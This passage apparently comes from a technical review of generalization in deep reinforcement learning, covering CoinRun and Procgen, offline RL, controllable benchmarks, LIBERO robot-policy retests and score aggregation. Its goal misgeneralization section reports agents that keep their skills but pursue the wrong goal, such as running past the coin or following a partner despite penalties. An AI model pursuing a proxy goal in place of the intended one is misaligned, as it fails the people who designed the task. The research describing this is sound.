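JERK's result raises more doubt about the benchmark. JERK is a short script that ignores the screen, explores by simple rules and replays its best action sequences more and more often. It beat PPO trained from scratch, even though the benchmark delays a quarter of new actions by one frame. This was possible because the rules let a program practise on the test level, so it can memorize that level too.

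PPO's zero-shot scores hardly rose after the first few million steps on the training levels. When PPO could also practice on the test levels, the benefit of earlier training stopped growing after about 50 million steps, although training scores continued to improve. Forty-seven training levels were apparently too few, but the Sonic games don't have the thousands more levels needed to check this.

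### How many levels CoinRun takes

Cobbe and colleagues wrote CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting any obstacles. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from one of 2³² possible random seeds.

They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels for 256 million steps each, however many levels there were. One more group got a new random level in every episode, about 2 million in all. They repeated everything five times with fresh training sets and compared a three-layer network, Nature-CNN, with a deeper one, IMPALA-CNN. The figures are the percentage of levels solved:

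| Training levels | Nature, training | Nature, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 500 levels of a simple game solved 99% of them but failed on a fifth of new levels. With only 100 training levels, a deeper network did no better on new levels than a shallower one, so the better network didn't make up for the very small training set. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network's success rate on new levels was more than 17 percentage points higher.

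The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize depends on the game. In a maze game that shows the agent only its immediate surroundings, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but 87% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only with around 128,000 training mazes.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried to reduce overfitting in agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. Covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles during training helped, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than any of the standard regularization methods. This is consistent with the maze study, which found only that noise doesn't help reliably. Random actions take an agent to more parts of its training levels, which improved generalization in the later four-room experiments.

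### Procgen

A result from one platform game might not apply to other games, so Cobbe and colleagues built 15 more. The resulting Procgen benchmark has 16 games, including CoinRun, a maze, a mining game and several shooters. In each game, the seed determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. All the games use the same 15 actions and 64 × 64 pixel images. At least 99% of levels are thought to be solvable.

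There are two standard versions of the generalization test:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 200 | 500 |
| Training steps | 25 million | 200 million |
| Test levels | Full distribution | Full distribution |
| Approximate graphics-processor time per game | 3 hours | 24 hours |

In code, two numbers define the split: the first level and the number of levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) sets them to 0 and 200 for training, and to 200 and 0 for testing, where 0 levels means unlimited. Starting the test at level 200 is a small change to the standard test that keeps training levels out of the test set.

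Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in the hard version. Agents strongly overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. They chose 500 levels for the standard test because agents are just beginning to generalize at about that number, which leaves room for better methods to show an improvement. They warn that in some games the gap is small only because the agents do badly on the training levels too.

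In many of the games, training scores went up as the training set grew past a certain size. In supervised learning they usually go down, because there is more to fit. For example, in an earlier variant of CoinRun with many coins scattered over platforms, agents averaged 14.0 on their training levels when trained on 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600, and 16.0 with an unlimited supply.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard levels. A larger set has more easy levels, where an agent can learn skills that it then uses on harder ones. That only works if the agent generalizes from one training level to another, so in these games generalization improves the training score as well as the test score. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the easy levels.

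Larger networks also did better, as is often true of image classifiers. Doubling or quadrupling the number of channels in each layer of the IMPALA network, which multiplies the parameters by about 4 or 16, improved test scores after training on 500 levels. It also made agents learn faster when every level was new. The small Nature network, common in Atari research, almost completely failed to train.

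### The same levels in a fixed order

In one Procgen experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels. Every episode began on the first level, and an agent that finished a level moved on to the next until it failed. Atari games work in roughly this way. For the test, Cobbe and colleagues drew the sequence of levels at random.

In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels of the fixed sequence, which made their training scores look like steady progress. They did poorly on random sequences because they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

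The experiment isolates the effect of the fixed sequence because it used the same games, level generator and learning algorithm that had produced agents able to generalize. The number of levels was unlimited, but an agent had to pass each one to see the next, so it got most of its practice on the first few and rarely went beyond the twentieth. Its training score measured how far it could get through that one sequence.

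A random sequence changes the levels as well as their order, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two the agents had memorized. Shuffling the first twenty levels would have distinguished them by changing only the order. The experiment also doesn't prove that Atari agents are equally brittle, but it shows that a rising score in a game with a fixed order is very weak evidence of general skill.

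### One level, a few, or nearly all

When a seed determines everything about a level, a tester can't choose what differs between training and test. Kirk and colleagues point out that the only meaningful decision left is how many levels to train on, which gives three protocols:

- **A:** train on one level and test on the full distribution.
- **B:** train on a small set of levels and test on the full distribution. Procgen does this.
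- **C:** train on the full distribution except for a few random levels, and test on those. Researchers commonly do this with MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds, and with the dungeon game NetHack.

Protocol A tests whether an agent can work out the rules of a game from one level. Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-based benchmark that uses it, probably because it is so hard. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) used a similar protocol with hand-designed levels of a simple Zelda game. Agents trained on one level got close to the maximum score there, but on other levels they often scored lower than a player pressing random buttons. Training on four levels helped only a little. Failures under this protocol can be hard to interpret, because the training level may not show all the rules. If it has no locked doors, for example,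 the agent can't be expected to know about keys.

Only Protocol B can measure overfitting, because it trains on a set of levels small enough to memorize and tests on a set too large to memorize. Repeating it with training sets of different sizes, as in CoinRun, shows how many levels a method needs to train on before it generalizes.

Under protocol C, there are usually too many training levels to memorize, so the gap will be close to zero for almost any agent. The unlimited row of the CoinRun table is nearly this case. In that row, the IMPALA network does better than the Nature network, 98% against 90%, which shows that it learns the game better. The same IMPALA network has a gap of 19 points when it trains on 500 levels, which can't be seen from the unlimited row. Kirk and colleagues say that C tests generalization only in a weak sense, but they still recommend it as the standard for all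 reinforcement learning because the usual alternative was to test on the training environment itself.

### Learning from recordings

Agents in all these experiments learn by playing. In offline learning, an agent learns only from recordings of someone else's play. This is useful in fields like medicine, where trial and error is dangerous. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded player's action from the screen. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards, with the aim of outperforming the recorded player.

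Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 1 million steps of play by trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. They trained six offline methods on the recordings and tested them on 100 new levels. All six did worse than PPO on both training and test levels. Behavioural cloning did best among them. It also came first on the test levels when half the recordings came from a much weaker agent, a setting where offline reinforcement learning is supposed to have the advantage.

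A faulty implementation could have produced the same result, so the researchers ran a control in which they trained and tested agents on a single level. With the mixed recordings, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat behavioural cloning in most games, as earlier studies had found. The offline reinforcement learning methods therefore worked, but their advantage didn't carry over to the experiments with many levels.

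They then tested the amount of data and its variety separately. Increasing the recordings from 1 million to 10 million steps on the same 200 levels raised scores slightly and left the gap about the same. Keeping 1 million steps but spreading them over up to 100,000 levels raised test scores substantially for every method compared, while training scores barely changed. However, they trained new PPO players for each number of levels. The players trained on 100,000 levels may have been better examples to copy, so variety might not explain all of the improvement.

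*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared methods in four multi-agent environments. An offline reinforcement learning method, rather than behavioural cloning, came first on held-out tasks in every environment. The paper suggests that this happened because its recordings were more mixed in quality. That can't be the whole explanation, since Mediratta and colleagues also tried mixed recordings, though theirs came from only two levels of skill.

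Pessimism is another possible cause. An offline agent can't try out an action to see whether it is as good as it looks, so many methods assign low values to actions that are missing from the recordings. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that generalization depends on where the pessimism falls, not how much of it there is. In their example, a robot arm has to reach a central target. It trains with its shoulder in four positions around a circle and is tested at every other angle. The task is the same from each position, so the agent should value its actions the same way from each.

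They proved that, for an idealized, infinitely wide network, any amount of pessimism is harmless if it is equal across the four positions and leaves the best action far enough ahead. Even mild pessimism can ruin performance at new angles if it differs between positions, which can happen when the recordings are uneven. In their experiments with the arm, the best fix was to penalize the policy for acting differently in rotated copies of the same situation. They haven't shown that uneven pessimism accounts for the Procgen results, where the levels have no such symmetry.

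### Recent results on Procgen

Procgen is still in regular use, and several different kinds of change have improved test scores on it. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes one, prioritized level replay, which estimates how much an agent could still learn from each training level and returns more often to those with the most potential. In Procgen's easy version, this significantly reduced the gap between training and test scores in 7 of the 16 games, and in 10 when combined with UCB-DrAC, a method that trains on altered images.

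The network's design matters at least as much. The standard IMPALA network divides the image into a grid of features and feeds every cell into the next layer. *Impoola* (2025) instead averages the features over the whole grid. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) combined this averaging with images of up to 112 × 112 pixels instead of 64 × 64.

The standard network needs more weights to process sharper images. At twice its original width, the network has 64 features in each grid cell, and the next layer has 256 units. Increasing the image resolution from 64 to 112 pixels per side enlarges the grid from 8 × 8 to 14 × 14 cells, so the number of weights between the two layers rises from about 1.0 million to 3.2 million. If each feature is averaged over the grid, that number is about 16,000 at any resolution.

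Across all 16 games, the best version of the averaging network scored 28% higher than the best version of the standard one. The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects. In one of the games, it can be hard to tell at 64 pixels which way the player's fish is facing. Some of what had looked like poor generalization may therefore have been caused by images that lacked detail. These scores aren't directly comparable with older ones, because the agents see a sharper picture of the same levels.

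Results on a few games are less conclusive. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty for complicated functions to the policy network. With the penalty, networks trained on 500 hard levels reached higher test scores in three games and learned faster in a fourth, but the paper reports results for only those four games.

Even the test procedure can change which agent looks good. A tester can sample actions from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared the two on eight games after 8 million steps of training, about a third of the usual budget for the easy setting. In the mining game, the same trained networks averaged 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while completely random actions averaged 1.17. In Fruitbot,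 taking the most probable action scored higher than sampling, 25.8 against 22.9.

The mining result probably occurs because a deterministic agent can repeat a failed move forever, like the maze agent that keeps walking into a wall, though Keshari didn't isolate the cause. Keshari also checked twelve published Procgen codebases. Eleven tested on held-out levels, and nine of those sampled actions at random, though nothing in their test code explicitly specified this.

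Keshari also recommends reporting the score of random play on both the training and test levels. In Heist, a game about collecting keys to reach a gem, agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on their training levels, where random play scored 3.54. On new levels, the agents were indistinguishable from random play after 8 million steps, and training them to 25 million steps brought no improvement.

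## Controlling what differs between training and test environments

Every new Procgen seed changes a level's layout, artwork and enemies at once. When agents that have learned their training levels of Heist do no better than random play on new levels, a researcher can't tell from the scores whether the unfamiliar maze, colours or key positions caused the failure. Kirk and colleagues argue that purely seed-based benchmarks can therefore measure only a general form of generalization. To trace a failure to one kind of change, a researcher would have to label the generated levels or split the level generator into parts.

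A controllable benchmark has settings that the tester can choose directly, such as the strength of gravity or the colour of the background. The tester can change one setting, keep the rest fixed and see how far the score drops.

### Four kinds of change

Kirk and colleagues sort the differences between levels by the part of the CMDP that they affect:

| What varies | Part of the CMDP | Example for a robot arm |
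|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Starting distribution p | The cup stands on the left, not the right |
| Dynamics | Transition function T | The cup is heavier |
| Appearance | Observation function φ | The camera hangs at another angle |
| Reward | Reward function R | The robot should fetch the plate, not the cup |

A 2021 survey counted what varies in 55 environments suitable for generalization tests. The starting state varied in 42 of them, appearance in 29, reward in 20 and dynamics in 19. Most environments varied more than one of these. Ten varied only appearance, nine only the starting state and one only the dynamics. None varied only the reward.

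The imbalance exists mostly because some kinds of variation are harder to build than others. Moving or repainting objects is easy, while varying the physics takes a simulator designed for it. If the reward varies, the agent also needs some indication of the current goal to satisfy the principle of unchanged optimality.

### Interpolation, new combinations and extrapolation

A tester also has to decide how far the test values lie from the training values. Kirk and colleagues explain the options with a simulator that has two settings, friction and gravity. In some training levels, friction is between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the others, gravity is between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. They classify possible test levels as follows:

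| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | New combination |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | New combination |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation |

An interpolation test uses a level within the training set. A new-combination test pairs values that the agent has met separately but never together. An extrapolation test uses at least one value outside the training range. New combinations are hard in this example because at least one of the two settings was 1 in every training level, so the agent had no chance to learn how low friction and low gravity interact. Varying both together in training, even a little, would make all of these tests easier.

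The survey also defines new combinations geometrically, as those inside the convex hull of the training values, which is the area a rubber band stretched around them would enclose. Here the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. Both of the survey's examples of new combinations fall outside this triangle, so the definition by separate ranges is the better choice.

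Some settings have no natural order. There is no value between a brick wall and a painted one, so a tester can only combine familiar walls with other settings in new ways or introduce a completely new wall. Kirk and colleagues rank the resulting tests from easiest to hardest:

1. A new value between training values on an ordered scale, such as friction
2. A familiar value of an unordered setting in a new combination
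3. A value beyond the training range on an ordered scale
4. A completely new value of an unordered setting, such as an unknown type of object

This is a judgement about what is likely, not a measured result. A test also gets harder as more settings are outside their training range at once, and easier as the number and variety of training levels grow. More practice on the same levels helps only up to a point. For the last two kinds of test, according to the survey, there is no reason to expect a standard reinforcement learning method to succeed without prior knowledge from another source, such as related environments.

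### What different benchmarks let a tester change

Controllable benchmarks differ a lot in which of the four things they expose:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | What the tester can vary |
|---|---|---|
| MiniHack | Explores grid dungeons | Starting state, including the whole map |
| CARL | Solves assorted control tasks and games | All four, but not all in any one environment |
| Distracting Control Suite | Controls simulated bodies from images | Appearance: colours, backgrounds, camera angle |
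| Meta-World | Handles objects with a robot arm | Starting state and reward |
| XLand | Plays 3D games with stated goals | All four |
| Kinetix | Controls 2D machines of jointed shapes | Starting state and dynamics |
| Building2Building | Heats and cools buildings | Dynamics, reward, available actions and building type |

MiniHack is an example of the design that Kirk and colleagues recommend, which combines control with procedural generation. A researcher describes the important parts of a level in a special-purpose language, and a generator fills in the rest, so researchers don't have to design thousands of maps by hand.

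The results from these benchmarks are hard to compare because they define success differently. In the Distracting Control Suite, no method available in 2021 could handle the hardest combinations of visual changes. That year, DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team reported that an XLand agent earned some reward on every held-out evaluation level that a human could solve, though earning some reward is a lenient standard. Agents trained on random Kinetix levels later solved some hand-designed ones without further training.

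*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux et al., 2026) separates the kinds of change most explicitly. The benchmark has 6,000 simulated buildings of six types, and an agent controls equipment such as fans and dampers. One test changes the goal, for example by adding a penalty for energy use. Another keeps the goal but changes the climate and the building's construction. In a third, an agent that has controlled only the air flow in a small office must also control the air temperature, which raises its number of actions from 5 to 10. The usual CMDP doesn't cover this change, because its levels all share the same actions. The last test changes the type of building.

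For the test of dynamics, they used 100 held-out houses and three kinds of PPO agent. The first kind trained on a new house in every episode. The second did the same but also received facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction. The third kind were specialists, each trained in its own test house, so their results show what is achievable rather than how well an agent generalizes. The specialists did best by a wide margin, and the agents with facts about the house beat those without. In contrast, the four-legged robot of Ndir and colleagues learned worse when it was given its own body mass. The general agents did well in most houses but failed badly in a few, which an average would partly hide.

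A bad test score can also mean that the task is hard to learn. Taboga and colleagues trained separate PPO agents in eight houses with a constant target temperature. In one season, the agents beat a conventional controller in all eight houses, and in the other they lost in all eight. These agents didn't have to generalize to another house, so poor generalization can't explain their losses. An agent trained specifically for the test environment is therefore a useful control when a general agent does badly.

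### Retesting robots that had nearly solved their benchmark

Some controlled tests from 2025 and 2026 use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects on and around a table. Developers use LIBERO to evaluate vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" and output arm movements. People controlling the arm recorded 50 demonstrations of each task. The standard test has 40 tasks in four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), and many models succeed more than 90% of the time.

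Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A high score therefore shows interpolation within a very narrow range. They made a new version of the benchmark that changes one thing at a time. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, reprint its leaderboard, which gives these average success rates over the four suites:

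| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects look different | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Instruction has new wording | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Task moves to another table | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Objects swap places | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0% | 0% | 1% |

An overall average would hide this pattern. OpenVLA averages 52%, although it never succeeded when objects swapped places or the task changed. The first two changes leave the correct movements the same, so a policy that repeats a trained motion can still succeed.

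When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper anyway. It made almost the same movements when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on separately, but it failed when one instruction asked for both, which is a new combination in the sense of the friction and gravity example. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the high scores largely reflect "rote memorization".

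A software flaw makes the last row of the table hard to interpret. When LIBERO-PRO changes a task, it writes the new instruction inside the task file, but the standard loader takes the instruction from the file's name, which still describes the old task. A robot that receives the old instruction and follows it perfectly will score zero. Singh and Kanjilal couldn't determine which instruction the models on the leaderboard had received. They cite an informal retest, posted in an online discussion, in which π0.5 succeeded on 26% of the new tasks when it got the right instruction and 4% when it got the file name. The 26% is far below its usual 97%, but also far above 1%.

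The position test doesn't have this problem, because the instruction stays the same. Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 on the Object suite with the target moved by increasing distances along one direction of the table:

| Distance moved | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 97% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% |
| 14 cm | 60% | 88% |
| 21 cm | 40% | 91% |
| 28 cm | 11% | 87% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 45% |

The last row understates what a policy could do, because at 35 cm the target was out of the arm's reach in half of the tasks. On the tasks where the arm could reach the target, RageVLA, a small model that Singh and Kanjilal built to cope with such changes, succeeded 83% of the time, while π0.5 still never succeeded. A tester who extrapolates far enough can easily create an impossible level and mistake the policy's failure on it for a failure to generalize.

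### Which changes do the most damage

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of change. These are the success rates in percent for three of the models:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
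| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |

The three models score within three points of each other before anything is changed, but they have different weaknesses. UniVLA fails almost completely when the camera viewpoint changes, while π0 does worst when the arm starts in a different pose. A benchmark that changed everything at once would show only that all three get worse.

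The layout change is milder here than in LIBERO-PRO, partly because it includes cases where the target stays in place and unfamiliar objects appear around it. Several models performed well with the extra objects but much worse when the target moved.

New wording had little effect because the models mostly ignored the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success hardly changed on the Object suite and dropped a lot only on the Long suite, where tasks have several steps. They also changed the target in both the instruction and the success check, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell to nearly zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

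Two changes together can do more harm than their separate effects suggest. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If each change removes a fixed share of the successes independently of the other, then

$$s_{11}\,s_{00} = s_{10}\,s_{01}$$

If a robot succeeds 100% of the time with no changes and 80% of the time under either of two changes alone, the formula predicts 64% success under both. The measure that Fei and colleagues use is negative when success under both changes is lower than predicted. It was consistently negative for OpenVLA-OFT across pairs of six changes, with 2,000 trials per condition. Testing one factor at a time can therefore diagnose a weakness, but it overestimates how well a robot will perform when it meets several changes at once.

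### Are the motions memorized?

Robots that reach for a bottle that isn't there do not seem to be simply repeating fixed movements, the way an agent can repeat a fixed sequence of button presses in a platform game. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the main camera, three models that also had a camera on the robot's wrist still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. These results are not conclusive, because black frames are themselves a drastic change. But π0.5 also picked up 60% of objects that were 14 cm from their usual place, which it could hardly have done with a fixed motion.

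The policies more likely learned to go roughly to a familiar place and then adjust using what they see nearby. This rule depends too much on the training layouts, but it differs from storing an answer for each demonstration. A leave-one-out test on the demonstrations would measure memorization more directly.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), by a group that includes several of the LIBERO-PRO researchers, describes the same kinds of failure as its predecessor but is more cautious, saying that they "do not by themselves establish memorization". It also tests 17 policies on 22 changes made before an episode and 20 made during it, such as moving the target while the arm is reaching. The average success rate fell by 25 to 42 percentage points with changes made before the episode and by 17 to 33 with changes made during it. Success on the original tasks didn't reliably predict which policy would do best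 under these changes. FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 on the original tasks (97.8% against 93.3%) but less often when changes came during the episode (70.1% against 73.8%).

### Policies that hold up better

Newer models don't always fix the problem. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) describes PatchWAM, which succeeds on 98.4% of the original tasks but 8.8% with changed positions and 5.0% with changed tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success on LIBERO-Plus overall and 96.2% when only the arm's starting pose changes, but about 60% for new camera viewpoints and new layouts.

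More varied training data help, especially with the factor that varies. Fei and colleagues trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful episodes in varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. The same software generated the variations for training and testing, so the camera test now largely measured interpolation rather than extrapolation. Training on varied conditions is a good way to build a robust robot, but the new score no longer measures how the robot copes with kinds of change it hasn't trained on.

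Singh and Kanjilal took the same approach further with RageVLA. They moved and rotated the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations at random, kept the roughly 130,000 adapted demonstrations that still worked in simulation, and trained a policy that receives a list of the objects and their positions. The policy succeeded 59% of the time when objects swapped places and 52% on new tasks. It has 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5. The random placement could produce the swapped layouts, so success on them is also mostly interpolation. They changed the data and the inputs together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

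They did check whether the policy uses the positions. In LIBERO's original layouts, where a memorized motion would work, they gave each object on the list another object's position and left the camera images unchanged. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. Because they changed only the list, the drop is good evidence that the policy's movements depend on it. We can learn more about how a policy works from this kind of intervention than from another success rate.

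Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, instead trained without demonstrations. They used reinforcement learning on an open-weight language model that reasons in words before every movement, and rewarded it only for completing a task. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%, which is well below the best VLA models. But it succeeded 57.4% of the time on new tasks in familiar scenes and 57.5% with swapped positions. It also solved 39.0% of the Long suite before training on any of those tasks, compared with 0.4% for the original model.

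Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning about a task may generalize better than imitating demonstrations. Their experiment can't show whether reasoning made the difference, because their model and π0.5 differ in size and original training as well as method. They took π0.5's score of 0.75% on new tasks from the LIBERO-PRO results, so the doubt about which instruction it received applies to that comparison too. The comparison on swapped positions, 57.5% against 20.8%, is more reliable.

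The highest scores come from systems in which a language model writes a program for the robot. *ASPIRE* (2026) reports 98% on the Object suite with changed positions, and *ReWeave* (2026) reports 98.75% across 80 tasks with changed positions or goals. These results are not zero-shot in the same sense. According to *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), ASPIRE developed a separate program for each task and each kind of change in the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, and could debug it on 15 practice layouts with that change, so only the layouts were new at test time. Without the debugging, its programs for the Object suite succeeded in only 24% of trials. ReWeave also went through rounds of development on many of its tasks.

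### When two features always go together in training

In LIBERO's demonstrations, the soup is always in nearly the same place. Reaching for the soup and reaching for that place therefore require the same movements, so training does not favor learning one over the other. Only a test in which the two require different movements can show which one the policy learned.

CoinRun has the same ambiguity, since the coin is always at the far right of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on many generated levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agents still jumped over pits and avoided monsters, but they often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

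These agents handled new layouts skilfully, so they had not overfitted to particular levels. Training on more levels of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the coin would have been at the end of every one. The near-perfect scores that Cobbe and colleagues reported on new CoinRun levels therefore don't show whether an agent has learned to look for the coin or only to run to the right.

Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels, and the agents then missed it much less often. If 2% of the levels have a moved coin, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 2% of the available reward. But on those levels, getting the coin and reaching the end require different behaviour, so training can favour getting the coin. Wandering helped the agents in *Explore-Go* for the same reason. Adding levels with a moved coin works only if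 the designer has noticed which two features go together.

In another of the study's examples, a mouse in a maze game always found cheese in the upper right corner during training, and in testing it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In a game with keys and chests, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful in testing, the agent collected far more than it could use.

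### A skill that transfers and a goal that doesn't

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. It may lose its skill and do nothing useful, or it may keep its skill and use it for the wrong goal. The second is goal misgeneralization, and it can happen even if the reward function is correct, as in CoinRun, where the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded exactly that.

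In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it could learn by following a partner that knew the order. In the test, the partner visited the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent followed it anyway despite repeated penalties. The agent still moved around obstacles as well as before, but it had evidently learned the goal of following the partner instead of visiting the spheres in the right order.

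The return alone can't tell these failures apart. Suppose the coin is on a ledge in the middle of the level. An agent that falls into the first pit has a return of 0, and so does an agent that crosses every pit and runs past the coin. Their generalization gaps are the same too, if both always got the coin in training. To see the difference, a tester needs to score the same test episodes with a second reward function. Let R pay for collecting the coin and R′ for reaching the end of the level, and write J_R and J_R′ for the expected returns under each. Goal misgeneralization then has this pattern:

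$$J_R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) \approx J_{R'}(\pi, C_{\text{train}}), \qquad J_R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}) \ll J_{R'}(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

In the test, the agent that falls into the pit scores badly under both R and R′, while the agent that runs past the coin scores badly under R but well under R′.

Any behaviour, even falling into pits, maximizes some reward function, so the test is informative only if R′ fits what the agent did in training and is difficult enough that a high score takes skill. The test is also more convincing if the tester chooses R′ before seeing the results.

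The same method would help with the robots. When a VLA model fails a new task in a familiar scene, the success check records a zero whether the arm moves aimlessly or competently puts the wrong item in the basket. Scoring the episode against the old task as well would show whether the model lost the skill or pursued the wrong goal. The tester would still have to check which instruction the robot received, because a robot that received the old instruction and carried it out has not failed.

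## Scores, random variation and reused test sets

A published score usually summarizes thousands of episodes in one number. Researchers decide how to weight the games, how many training runs to do and which version of a method to report. These decisions can change which method ranks first, even when the training and test levels are properly separated.

### From episodes to one number

For a benchmark like Procgen, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

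1. Train an agent on one game and average its return over many test episodes.
2. Repeat the training several times, since the results vary.
3. Rescale the returns so that different games are comparable.
4. Average over runs and games.

The third step is necessary because games pay out on different scales. In Procgen's easy version, a perfect CoinRun score is 10, while a nearly perfect score in the shooting game StarPilot is 64. Cobbe and colleagues therefore use the normalized return:

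$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

R is the agent's average return in the game. R_min is the average return of an agent trained without seeing the screen. R_max is the highest achievable return in most games, but for StarPilot and Fruitbot it is PPO's score after 8 billion steps of training. In the easy version of Heist, R_min is 3.5 and R_max is 10. Keshari's agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels, which gives a normalized return of (6.94 − 3.5) / (10 − 3.5) = 0.53.

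The choice of constants can decide a ranking. In CoinRun, R_min is 5, because even a blind agent gets the coin in about half the levels. Here are two invented agents, scored with that constant and with 0 instead:

| Agent | CoinRun return | StarPilot return | Average if CoinRun's R_min is 5 | Average if CoinRun's R_min is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 20 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| B | 8 | 30 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

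Agent A scores higher than agent B with the official constant but lower with the other. A one-point lead in CoinRun counts as 0.2 with the official constant but only 0.1 with the other.

Cobbe and colleagues take the mean score across games, which is reasonable because normalized returns in Procgen nearly always fall between 0 and 1. Atari scores have no such upper limit. Researchers usually scale them so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out that two methods score above 50 in the game James Bond. That game alone adds more than 0.9 to their mean over 55 games, almost as much as playing every game at human level would. The median avoids this problem, but an agent can score zero in nearly half the games without changing it.

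Some Procgen papers reintroduced the outlier problem by dividing each score by PPO's. If a method matches PPO in 15 games and quadruples a very low PPO score in the sixteenth, its average normalized score is 1.19, which looks like a general improvement of 19%.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and games, drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. For the scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2, 1.5 and 8, the mean is 1.5, the median is 0.5 and the interquartile mean is 0.6. The interquartile mean is a good default for comparing algorithms, but it can leave out failures that matter for generalization. If an agent fails completely in 4 of 16 games, all its runs in those games may fall in the lowest quarter and be dropped. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest plotting the whole distribution of scores and reporting the optimality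 gap, the average shortfall from a target such as human-level play.

### Variation between training runs

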